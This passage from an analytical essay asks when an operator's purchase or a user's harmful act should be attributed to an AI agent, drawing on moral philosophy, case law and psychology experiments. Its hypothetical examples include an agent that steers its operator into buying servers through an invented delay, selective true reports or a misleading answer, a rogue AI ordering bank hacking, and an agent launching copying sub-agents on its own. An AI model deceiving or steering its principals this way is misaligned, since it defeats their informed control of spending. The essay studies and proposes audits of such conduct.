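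*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) discusses a suggestion by David O'Brien that the doctrine of double effect could prevent paralysis. If the constraint covers only harms that we intend or use as a means, the driver does not violate it. Merely foreseen harms can still make an act wrong, but only if they outweigh its expected benefits. However, this seems to allow someone to run over one person on the way to rescuing five, which most people who believe in constraints would forbid.

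Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, proposes a different limit. If an act raises nobody's *ex ante* risk of harm, meaning the risk before the outcome is known, then the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against letting it happen. The drive to the supermarket is as likely to save any given person as to kill them, so it raises nobody's risk. An answer that one reader in ten thousand will misuse raises a risk if readers would be less likely to do the same harm without it.

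The wide test should count a foreseen response only if the AI's act makes that response more likely than the alternative would have. MacAskill and Mogensen reject a related reply with the example of a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more people on board. Everyone in town might be safer with such an ambulance, but they think it would still be wrong for the town to use it. The example is less of a problem for attribution, because there we can compare the chances of one particular event. Using the ambulance makes it more likely that an ambulance will deliberately run someone over, even if it makes the town safer.

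The arms trader is a harder case for this limit. His sale doesn't make the murders more likely, because a competitor would have supplied the weapons. Under the limit, then, he doesn't count as bringing the murders about, and anyone who still thinks he should refuse to sell needs a separate objection to taking part. The same is true of an AI that gives out dangerous information available on any search engine.

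### How likely must the response be?

Sidgwick's phrase "certain or probable" sets a rough threshold. In the ordinary sense of "probable", it covers a purchase with an 80% chance of happening but not one with a 5% chance. Counting only effects that are certain would be too lenient because, as MacAskill and Mogensen point out, it would permit reckless endangerment.

Ashton makes the threshold exact in his definition of *oblique intent*, the legal idea that a virtually certain side effect may count as intended although nobody wanted it. Let *a* be the agent's act, *r* a result it intends and *s* a side effect. The agent obliquely intends *s* if at least one of these conditions holds:

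1. Pr(*s* given *a*) > C
2. Pr(*s* given *a* and *r*) > C

C is a number between 0 and 1 whose value Ashton does not specify. Neither condition includes the agent's utility, so an auditor who knows which result the agent intended can apply them without knowing what the agent values.

The second condition covers plans that will probably fail. In Ashton's example, a man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. The bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, so the passengers will probably live. But they will certainly die if his plan succeeds, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

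In the expected purchase, the agent intends to inform the operator. If she reads every report and buys servers 80% of the time, both probabilities are 0.8. The purchase counts if the threshold C is 0.5, but not if C is 0.95, which is closer to virtual certainty.

When the probability of a purchase is 5%, the result depends on *why* it is so low. If the operator reads every report but seldom buys anything, the probability is 0.05 both overall and given that the agent informs her, so the purchase doesn't count at either threshold. If she reads only one report in twenty but always buys servers when she does, the overall probability is still 0.05, but the probability given that the agent informs her is 1, so the purchase counts however high the threshold is. This seems right, because the agent can't inform her without also causing a purchase.

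The first condition needs a small change because it counts responses that were likely anyway. If the operator has already decided to buy, the purchase may be 99% likely whatever the agent writes, yet it still meets the condition. Ashton notices a similar oddity in his own example, where the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping. Measuring how much the agent's action raises the probability of the response, compared with the alternative, would exclude such a purchase and also incorporate Unruh's limit.

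A more serious fault is that a probability threshold doesn't account for how bad the response is. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a button that brings you a modest benefit and has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. Just before pressing it, you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. Under the threshold, you have no reason to reconsider, but you obviously should. The threshold also excludes the response with a 1 in 10,000 chance, because that chance is far below any plausible threshold in each of the ten million conversations.

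### How bad must it be?

A threshold could depend on severity alone. For example, the company could attribute to the agent any purchase of more than five servers that the agent recognised as possible, however unlikely. A purchase of ten would count whether its probability was 80% or 5%. This protects the company against rare disasters, but almost any answer could lead someone to do something terrible, so a widely used AI would again have reason to refuse most questions.

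MacAskill and Mogensen argue that probability and severity both matter. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose the company attributes a purchase to the AI if the expected number of extra servers is greater than one. An 80% chance that the operator will buy ten servers gives an expected 8, so that purchase counts. A 5% chance of the same purchase gives 0.5, so it doesn't count. A 5% chance that the operator will buy a thousand servers gives 50, so that purchase counts even though it is unlikely.

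But it is odd for the answer to "did the agent obtain these servers?" to depend on how many there were. Severity seems more relevant to whether the agent should have gone ahead. A fixed limit also works badly at scale. If it applies to each conversation, it misses small chances that add up, and if it applies to the total, any system with enough users will exceed it, however helpful its answers are. Comparing the expected harm with the expected benefit avoids this problem, because both grow with use.

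### Attribution with a duty attached

A third approach attributes to the agent every foreseen response that its act makes more likely, but doesn't treat each one as a breach. For each attributed response, the agent must take reasonable steps to make it less likely, and may go ahead only if the benefit outweighs the remaining harm. The first duty resembles Walzer's demand that soldiers make some sacrifice to reduce the harm they foresee, and the second resembles the proportionality condition in Mangan's statement of double effect.

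Suppose answering the operator's question is worth 5 to the company, and an unnecessary purchase costs it 4. The agent could add a sentence about the cheaper method, which is to run the job over two nights on the existing machines. The operator loses 0.2 by reading the sentence.

If the chance of a purchase is 80%, the plain report has an expected loss of 3.2. An extra sentence that lowers the chance to 30% reduces that loss by 2, which is more than the 0.2 lost to reading it, so the agent must include it. The total expected loss is then 1.4, well below 5, so the agent may send the report. If the chance starts at 5%, the expected loss is 0.2. Lowering the chance to 2% would reduce the loss by 0.12, which is less than the loss from reading the sentence, so the agent may send the plain report.

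The order of the two duties matters. If an unnecessary purchase cost the company 10, the plain report at 80% would have an expected cost of 8 and fail the comparison, but the report with the extra sentence would have an expected cost of 3.2 and pass. An agent that did the comparison first might refuse to answer a question it could have answered safely.

The table below compares the approaches for an operator who reads every report and would buy ten servers.

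| Approach | Purchase 80% likely | Purchase 5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick's "certain or probable" | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Ashton's definition, C = 0.5 | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Ashton's definition, C = 0.95 | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Severity threshold of five servers | Counts | Counts |
| More than one expected server | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Attribution with duties | Counts, and the agent must mention the cheaper method | Counts, and the agent may send the plain report |

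Only the last approach specifies what the agent should do about a response it foresees, and it lets the operator have her answer in both cases. One weakness is that the easiest way to make a purchase less likely is often to hide the delay, which would bring back the clingy agent. The duty to reduce unwanted responses therefore has to exclude deception, pressure and anything that takes the decision away from the operator. The agent may still add a true and relevant fact, or remove an option that it created itself.

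The other weakness is that the agent makes the estimates itself. An agent that wants servers may overestimate the value of its report or underestimate the chance of a purchase. This is a good reason to keep a flat prohibition on planned purchases and to use the duties only for responses that the agent merely foresees. Even for those responses, someone other than the agent should set the figures for common cases.

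For a system with millions of users, the developer has to be the one who takes foreseen responses into account. If a change of wording lowered the chance of a harmful response from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, nobody could notice the effect in any one conversation, but it would prevent about 500 harmful responses over ten million conversations.

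## What do law and developers' rules require when a human chooses freely?

The narrow and wide tests depend on what the agent planned or expected, and leave out the operator, who could have read the report and kept the company's money. Lawyers have long argued about whether a free choice like hers breaks the causal link between one person's act and its results. Their answers depend on how freely the second person chose and on what the first person was trying to do.

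### The last free act

The standard account comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's 1959 book on causation in the law. They argued that when we trace a harm back to its cause, we usually stop at a free, informed and deliberate human act. If a roof falls in because a neighbour secretly weakened it, we name the neighbour as the cause. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. An act doesn't break the chain of causation if the person was deceived or under pressure. Hart and Honoré also recognise inducement, in which one person gives another a reason to act, such as an offer of money.

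By this standard, when an operator asks a question, gets an accurate answer and buys servers, the purchase counts as her own act. In the misread approval, she didn't know what she was buying, so her click doesn't break the chain of causation. The planned purchase is harder to classify. The agent wrote to her to get her to buy, which looks like inducement, but it offered her nothing and told her only a fact she would have wanted to know.

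The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought Hart and Honoré were too ready to treat free choices as breaking the causal chain. In his essay "Causing Voluntary Actions", he argued that one person can cause another's fully voluntary act, and that an act is less likely to break the chain the more predictable it is. This favours the wide test, since an operator who buys servers after every late report is highly predictable. But being predictable doesn't make her less free. An honest cashier will predictably hand in a lost wallet, and she still deserves credit. Feinberg may well be right about causation, but his argument doesn't settle whether a rule against obtaining servers should cover everything an agent causes.

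Courts also have to decide whether the first person contributed to the outcome at all. The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* explains that this outcome can be another person's action. The usual test is whether the outcome would have happened without the first person's act. This test fails when two arsonists set separate fires that reach a house at the same moment, because either fire alone would have burned the house. Hart and Honoré therefore proposed that an act contributes if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is enough to produce the outcome, as setting each fire is.

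The entry then applies the proposal to accomplices. A man pays a killer to murder his enemy. A dealer sells the killer a gun, and a friend reminds him how much he hates the victim. Both the dealer and the friend count as contributing, even if they made no difference because the killer could have found another gun and needed no reminding. Hart and Honoré were reluctant to call this kind of help straightforwardly causal.

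A wide test that counts only the responses an act makes more likely excuses the dealer, as it does MacAskill and Mogensen's arms trader. The criminal law need not excuse the dealer, because it can hold people responsible for *complicity*, which means taking part in someone else's crime. A person can usually be an accomplice without having changed the outcome.

The legal scholar Sanford Kadish explained in 1985 why the law needs complicity as well as causation. If nobody can cause another person's free act, then someone who pays for a murder has not caused the death. Complicity instead derives the payer's guilt from the killer's crime. There is no guilt to derive if the second person does no wrong, as when the operator buys servers it is entitled to buy.

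A different rule, *innocent agency*, covers people who do no wrong because they don't know what they are doing. If a doctor gives an unsuspecting nurse a syringe of poison and tells her to inject a patient, the law treats the doctor as the killer and the nurse as his instrument. An AI agent does something similar when it gets a signature from someone who doesn't realise she is ordering servers. Neither rule fits the planned purchase, because the operator knew what she was buying and broke no rule by buying it. The narrow test attributes to the agent an action that it was forbidden to take but that the person it prompted was free to take, and criminal law has had little reason to consider such actions.

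### Does intention matter by itself?

Intention might matter only because it tends to come with deception and pressure. An agent that intends a purchase has a reason to look for statements that will produce one, and false or frightening statements often work well. If that is the only reason intention matters, a company could ignore it and attribute a purchase to its agent only when the operator lacked the relevant facts or didn't choose freely.

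Two new cases help separate this *free-choice rule* from the other tests. In the *invented delay*, the agent wants servers, so it reports a delay that doesn't exist. In the *ambiguous answer*, the operator asks how late the job will be and the agent replies "two". It means days but knows she will think it means weeks and buy servers she doesn't need. The agent has no use for the servers and wrote "two" because that was short.

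| Case | Narrow test | Wide test | Free-choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned purchase, true report | Attributed | Attributed | Not attributed |
| Invented delay | Attributed | Attributed | Attributed |
| Expected purchase | Not attributed | Attributed | Not attributed |
| Ambiguous answer | Not attributed | Attributed | Attributed |

The free-choice rule is easier to apply because an auditor can compare a report with the facts without knowing why the agent wrote it. It also gives a better result for the ambiguous answer, which the narrow test permits.

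The paid murder shows that intention can matter even when nobody deceives or threatens anyone. The killer chooses freely and knows all the facts, but the man who paid him is still guilty. A neighbour who merely guessed what the killer would do, and sold him petrol for the drive, is in a much better legal position. The payer, unlike the neighbour, wanted the death and acted to bring it about.

But murder is wrong whoever commits it, so this doesn't tell us much about a purchase the operator was free to make. In most organisations, an employee who can't authorise spending is expected to make the case to someone who can. If he argues honestly and his manager agrees, nobody says he authorised the purchase. If a company only cares that a person with authority decides on good information, it should adopt the free-choice rule. If it also worries about an agent steering the budget by choosing what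 to report and when, it has a reason to care about intention even when every report is true.

### Purpose and knowledge

The law draws its own distinction between intention and foresight. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* describes the four mental states in the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. Under section 2.02 of the Code, a person acts purposely if a result is his conscious object, and knowingly if he is aware that the result is practically certain. He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if he should have been aware of one.

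The narrow test corresponds roughly to purpose. The wide test covers knowledge and part of recklessness, because an agent can foresee a purchase that is far from certain. Recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustifiable, so it involves weighing harm against benefit, which the wide test alone does not.

When people do harm directly, the law often treats purpose and knowledge alike. In the English case *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who hit a hard surface and died. The House of Lords held that a jury may find intention if death or serious injury was virtually certain to follow from the defendant's act and he knew it. This is called oblique intent, and Ashton later turned it into a formula. The Lords reduced the father's conviction from murder to manslaughter because the trial judge had told the jury that awareness of a "substantial risk"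 was enough.

The law usually requires more than foresight when the harm comes through another person's crime. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), a man sold counterfeit notes to a buyer, who resold them to a second buyer. Prosecutors argued that the original seller was an accomplice to the second buyer's crime because he knew the notes would probably be resold. Judge Learned Hand disagreed, writing that an accomplice must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court called this formulation canonical. Section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code likewise requires an accomplice to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence.

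So the same forecast can be enough to convict someone who does the harm directly but not someone who only helps. This difference makes sense because the person who commits the crime can be held responsible for it, and shopkeepers couldn't do business if they were liable for whatever they suspect their customers of planning. Both reasons apply to an AI that answers questions from the public, and they support using the narrow test for what users do with the answers.

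A seller's knowledge that a customer is committing a crime can be evidence that the seller intends to further it. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California court found no conspiracy between a man who ran a telephone answering service and the customers he knew were prostitutes. But the court said a jury could infer purpose from knowledge if the seller charged inflated prices, if his goods had no legitimate use, or if the volume of business was out of all proportion to legitimate demand. All these facts suggest that the seller has a stake in the crime. The court also left open the possibility that knowledge alone is enough when the crime is very serious.

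An earlier case, *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), shows how strong such evidence can be. A mail-order pharmacy sold morphine to a small-town doctor, who distributed it illegally. According to figures the Supreme Court repeated in *Smith & Wesson*, an average physician needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. This doctor bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction.

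An auditor could look for the same signs in an AI agent's messages. An agent that gains from a purchase, writes about delays much more often than the jobs justify, and keeps doing so after a warning probably isn't just keeping its operator informed.

### Guns and internet connections

Two recent U.S. Supreme Court decisions concern companies that knew in general what some customers would do. In *Smith & Wesson*, the Mexican government sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that traffickers had taken to drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most lawsuits against gun makers for crimes others commit with their guns, but it makes an exception for a manufacturer that knowingly broke a law on gun sales and so caused the harm. To fit the exception, Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by retail dealers.

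Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, accepted that some dealers make such sales and had little doubt that the manufacturers know it. She still found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting, for three reasons. First, an accomplice usually helps with a specific crime, and Mexico had identified none. A person can aid a whole category of crimes, but only if the help is pervasive and systematic. Second, failing to prevent a crime is rarely enough unless the person had a separate duty to act. Third, a seller whose ordinary business occasionally happens to assist a crime is not an accomplice, even if the seller knows that a fraction of customers will misuse the goods.

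In the morphine case that Mexico relied on, the pharmacy had pushed one doctor to buy more, whereas the gun manufacturers sold to everyone on the same terms and reached dealers only through independent distributors. Mexico also pointed to pistols with Spanish names and a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Kagan answered that these might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans as well as to the cartels.

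The Court ruled for the manufacturers because they had not tried to bring about the harm. It didn't decide whether they were a *proximate cause* of that harm, meaning a cause close enough for legal responsibility, so it also didn't decide whether the free choices of dealers, traffickers and gunmen had broken the chain of causation.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) involved a company with more specific knowledge. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a firm working for music companies sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. In the period at issue, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement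 identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

The Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. To prove this, the copyright owner must show either that the provider induced the infringement, as file-sharing companies had done by promoting their software as a tool for it, or that the provider tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers will infringe, and failing to stop them, isn't enough. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) notes that the majority seemingly rejected the standard of knowledge plus material contribution that appeals courts had used for over 50 years.

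Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the limit of two kinds of proof. She pointed out that under the common law, a court can sometimes infer intention from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may count as intending to help even if he would rather nobody was shot. Cox didn't know enough for this inference. A notice identified a connection but never the person who had used it, and a connection might serve a family, a neighbour with the password or an entire university.

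Sotomayor also described a customer who tells a new internet provider that he needs a connection because his last provider cut him off for piracy. Under the majority's rule, the new provider can sell him one without legal risk. She thought this was plainly wrong, and it is hard to disagree with her about what anyone ought to do.

Both decisions are about when companies must pay, and neither concerns AI, but their reasoning supports applying the narrow test when one reader in ten thousand misuses a general answer. A developer that knows there are such readers is in much the same position as a gun manufacturer that knows some dealers are crooked.

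The comparison is much weaker within a single conversation. Cox gave every subscriber the same connection and couldn't see who was using it. A conversational AI writes each answer for one person, often after that person has explained what it is for. If a user mentions that another chatbot refused to help because he was planning a fraud, the AI has more information about him than Cox had about any infringer. It can also tailor its answer to the fraud, even though the product has many lawful uses. The AI then looks more like the person who hands over the gun, and an overseer would be right to treat its knowledge as strong evidence against it.

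### Objective or effect

European legislators started from whether the person could make an informed choice. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits organisations from selling or using AI systems that employ subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies if a technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. The person must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

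The word "effect" makes the ban broader than either the narrow or the wide test, because it can apply even if nobody sought or foresaw the distorted decision. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, adds that a company need not have intended the harm. The ban is much narrower in other respects. It doesn't cover a true and plainly worded report, even one an agent wrote to get servers, because the operator can still make an informed decision. A deceptive order form might impair her judgement, but a few unnecessary servers would rarely amount to significant harm.

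The legislators thus removed the need to prove what an AI or its maker wanted, but required proof that a technique impaired someone's judgement and changed the decision. That is sometimes just as hard to prove, because it requires a comparison with what the person would have decided otherwise, and different people resist the same message to different degrees.

### What developers tell their models

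Developers can ask more of their models than courts ask of companies. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should think and behave. Anthropic wants Claude to hold direct harms to a higher standard than harms that occur through a third party's free actions. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who later breaks into a house. Anthropic considers the first locksmith more culpable but doesn't treat the teacher as blameless.

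In Anthropic's approach, a free choice reduces the weight of a harm without removing it. This is closer to the graded duties of the last section than to Hart and Honoré's view that a free choice breaks the causal chain. Claude should also consider how likely and how severe the harm is, and how much its help adds to what is freely available. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best way of responding to all of them, which lets it reason about a policy even though it can see only one conversation. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

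OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has used the example of a user looking for a shop that sells duct tape and knives. A model should normally help, but not if the user says he wants to murder someone. The information is harmless and easy to find elsewhere, so refusing may change nothing, but the model should still refuse because it would knowingly be helping. This is stricter than the rule in *Cox* and matches Sotomayor's view of the man who hands over the gun.

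In both examples the third party does something wrong, so neither shows how to treat the server purchase. A model that follows them has good reason to refuse to help a burglar, but they don't justify keeping quiet about a late job. The company would still need a separate rule about steering an operator towards a purchase she is entitled to make.

### An AI's intention and its maker's liability

Some legal scholars doubt that intention is a useful idea for AI. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs are like agents that lack intentions but still create risks for other people. In passages that Gervais and Nay quote, they say the law can either ascribe an intention to such an entity or hold people to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. Under such a standard, the company would have to take reasonable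 care over what its agent writes, and nobody would need to decide whether the agent planned the purchase or only expected it.

Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never depended on direct access to what people are thinking. They cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, in which a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later insisted that he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds, and American statutes recognise contracts formed by software that no human supervises at the time. Gervais and Nay see intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. They think the useful question is when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and that judges and lawmakers can answer it without assuming the AI is conscious.

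They also ran experiments on whether AI agents keep pursuing an objective after repeated failures and whether they invent negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. Bratman expected similar persistence from an agent with an intention. This persistence gives outsiders a way to test for functional intent, but it doesn't by itself show which human response an agent was relying on.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a more detailed way to collect such evidence after something has gone wrong. They would examine three features of an AI system:

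1. Its goal-directedness stands in for intent.
2. Its predictive processing stands in for foresight.
3. Its safety architecture stands in for a standard of care.

An investigator then places these features in a causal graph that connects the AI to its developers, the companies that adapted or deployed it, and its users. The graph resembles a causal influence model, but the investigator uses it to find out which humans were at fault.

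In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an AI called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot decides by itself to launch smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software, because it isn't a legal person. The user's request was lawful and too general to show that he knew about the copying or wanted it. Mukherjee and Chang want to use evidence about how CreatorBot worked to trace the human choices that shaped it.

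The first two features on their list correspond to the two tests. An agent that sought a purchase because of its goals would score highly on goal-directedness, while one that merely predicted the purchase would score highly only on prediction. The third feature depends on what the makers did to prevent harm, so it also fits Ayres and Balkin's approach. The two sides therefore disagree less about evidence than their papers' titles suggest. They differ mainly over whether an AI's apparent aims should matter when a court decides what its makers owe.

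All these proposals direct legal consequences at people. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think this won't be enough as AI agents work for longer with less supervision. They want the law to give AIs incentives of their own, through companies that humans own and AIs run. If such a company harmed someone, it could lose money and computing power that its AI managers need for their goals. The threat works only if the penalty reaches the AI that misbehaved, and a single task may involve many short-lived copies from several developers. This also makes it hard to attribute a person's action to an AI. If one copy of the scheduling agent decides that more servers would help and a second writes the report to the operator from the first copy's notes, the second may have had no plan.

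Attributing a purchase to an agent doesn't settle whether its maker is liable, whatever the law decides about AIs themselves. Suppose a carefully tested agent finds an unforeseeable way to steer its operator into a purchase. The narrow test attributes the purchase to the agent, but its makers may not have been negligent. Now suppose an agent that isn't trying to get servers keeps sending ambiguous answers, and operators keep buying the wrong equipment as a result. The narrow test attributes none of these purchases to the agent, but a developer that ignored complaints about the answers could well be liable for the losses.

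The law can even make someone pay without finding that they contributed to the harm. *Causation in the Law* gives the example of employers, who are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work whether or not the employers helped cause them. Gervais and Nay would use this doctrine and others like it to attribute an AI's conduct to the people behind it. They also observe that courts in recent AI cases have begun to consider product design and foreseeable use, a standard that can cover human responses the AI never predicted. A company can therefore give its agent a narrow rule that leaves it free to answer questions, and still have to pay for responses the company should have foreseen.

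## How do people judge intended and foreseen responses?

People will have to apply whichever test a company adopts. They write the agent's restrictions, label example messages to train it, and review what happened after an operator buys unneeded servers. If their view of what the agent intended depends partly on how they feel about the result, they could judge that the same message breaks a restriction in one case but not in another. Psychologists and philosophers have looked for this bias by giving people short stories to judge, at first about humans and later about robots and AI.

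### The chairman

The best-known experiment is in Knobe's (2003) *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*. A company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and also affect the environment. He doesn't care about the environment at all and approves the programme for the money. The programme harms the environment in one version of the story and helps it in the other. In both, he merely foresees the effect.

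Yet 82% of the people who read about the harm said he harmed the environment intentionally, and only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. Knobe got similar results from another pair of stories. This tendency to call bad side effects intentional, but not good ones, is known as the *Knobe effect*. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and also found a difference.

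Suppose a company tells its reviewers to attribute a purchase to the agent if the agent brought it about "intentionally". If the reviewers use the word as Knobe's readers did, most will attribute the expected purchase to the agent when the servers turn out to be a waste of money, but not when they are useful. They would be applying something like the wide test to bad purchases and the narrow test to good ones.

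### Means and side effects

The chairman's story contains only side effects, so it doesn't show whether people judge a means differently. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 published and unpublished studies, with 24,058 participants in total. In each study, people judged whether someone should cause a bad outcome, either as a means to something good or as a side effect of it. On average, they judged causing the outcome as a means more harshly.

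Much of the difference came from personal contact. In a typical story about a means, someone pushes a man off a bridge so that his body stops a trolley, while in a typical story about a side effect, someone flips a switch. The table shows the difference with and without such contact. The first two rows are in standard deviations, and the last compares the odds that people permit the side effect with the odds that they permit the means.

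| Type of study | Overall | With contact | Without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale, different people judge each case | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Rating scale, same people judge both cases | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Yes-or-no answers (odds ratio) | 4.9 | 7.2 | 2.2 |

(Feltz and May print 19.48 where the table has 7.2, but that figure lies outside their own confidence interval. The interval and the test statistic both fit 7.2, so theirs is probably a misprint.)

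An AI that writes to its operator never touches her, so the smaller numbers are the relevant ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.41 means about 61% of the time, a random reader of the means story will judge the act more harshly than a random reader of the side-effect story. With no difference, it would be 50%.

Even this small difference doesn't always appear. In a variant of the Loop case, a boulder behind the man would stop the trolley anyway, so hitting him is only a side effect. One study found that 56% of people said it was permissible to divert the trolley in the Loop and 72% in the variant. Two later studies found no difference. The figure was 89% for both cases in one study and 77% for both in the other. Feltz and May think the effect without contact is real and that the studies that found no difference were probably too small to detect it.

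Feltz and May leave open why contact matters so much. People may care about harm as a means only when it is also up close, or they may care about means in general and contact helps them notice one. The second possibility is more encouraging for the narrow test, because a company could help its reviewers notice a means by showing them the steps of the agent's plan. But Feltz and May included only judgements about what someone should do, not judgements of blame or responsibility, so their result concerns permissibility and not attribution.

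### A bias or a moral verdict?

On one reading of Knobe's result, the distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects is sound, but people misapply it when they dislike the outcome. They call the harm intentional to express their disapproval of the chairman. Knobe allowed for this possibility when he wrote that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal" and that side effects might be unintentional even if people call them intentional.

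On the other reading, people have no neutral distinction to misapply, because whether an effect is good or bad is part of what they mean by "intentional". This would be a serious problem for anyone who defends the narrow test by appealing to common sense, because the test is supposed to settle whether a purchase was the agent's doing before anyone asks whether the agent did wrong. If people must make a moral judgement to decide what was intentional, that order is reversed.

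The evidence doesn't clearly favour either reading. The studies in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* suggest that blameworthiness doesn't affect judgements of intentionality, which counts against the idea that people call the harm intentional in order to blame the chairman. But *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports that the asymmetry reversed once the experimenters removed wording about the agent's state of mind and clarified the question about moral responsibility. People then judged good consequences more intentional than bad ones, for humans and robots alike. If badness were simply part of the concept of intentionality, the story's wording should not have mattered so much.

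Feltz and May also cite several studies in which people called a harm less intentional when it was a side effect than when it was a means. So people can tell the two apart even when both are bad, which makes the first reading somewhat more plausible. In any case, the narrow test doesn't need the word "intentionally". A reviewer can ask whether the agent wrote the report *in order to* get servers. It would be strange to say that the chairman started his programme in order to harm the environment. The Knobe effect is a good reason to phrase the question this way, though a reviewer who dislikes the outcome may still be too quick to answer yes.

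### Earlier and later causes

When an operator buys servers after reading an agent's report, the agent's act comes earlier in the chain of events than hers. Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, asked people to rate the events in sequences that ended badly. In one experiment, people rated intentional actions as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional actions or physical events, and gave later events higher ratings than earlier ones. In a second experiment, people gave highly foreseeable actions higher ratings for both cause and blame.

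The operator's purchase is deliberate and comes last, so people will probably see it as the main cause of the new servers. The effect of foreseeability gives the wide test some support, since people evidently take account of some things that were not intended. But these judgements may not be about causation at all. According to Henne et al. (2021), the ratings of cause and blame in this research were highly correlated, and people may have called an action a cause partly because they blamed someone for it.

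Cushman (2008) found that people's judgements of whether an action was wrong depended mainly on what the agent believed and wanted. Their judgements of blame and punishment also depended on whether the agent had caused the harm. People were more lenient towards someone who tried and failed to cause a harm when the same harm then happened for another reason. If reviewers think like this, they might blame an agent less for trying and failing to get servers if head office happened to send some the next day. Their answers should depend less on this sort of luck if they are asked what the agent planned rather than how much to blame it.

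### When an AI gives the instruction

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied such chains with AI systems in them. They ran five online experiments with British and American participants, all about someone hacking bank accounts and causing millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how well it could foresee them and how much blame it deserved.

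In the first experiment, with 50 participants, a user asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack the accounts. Participants rated the AI 80 for causality and the user 42. The second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided. If the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user as the main cause. If the AI chose the hacking, they rated the AI higher, and whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference.

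The third experiment, with 160 participants, is the most relevant to the server purchase because the AI acts through a person. In one version, a rogue AI tells a man, Henry Brown, to get money by hacking into accounts at a particular bank, and he does. In the other, it tells him only to make money quickly, and hacking is his own idea. In both versions, the money is for the AI's own political campaign. The table compares these ratings with those from the second experiment, where the user gives the instruction.

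| Version | Causality (AI / human) | Blame (AI / human) | Foreseeability (AI / human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders hacking, AI does it | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| AI orders hacking, human does it | 56 / 84 | 57 / 87 | 65 / 76 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 27 / 93 | 26 / 94 | 32 / 81 |

When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, people rated the human as the greater cause in either role. A human who gave the order scored 82, while an AI scored 56. People rated the hacker higher when it had chosen the method, whether it was human or AI, but a human hacker still scored higher (93) than an AI (80).

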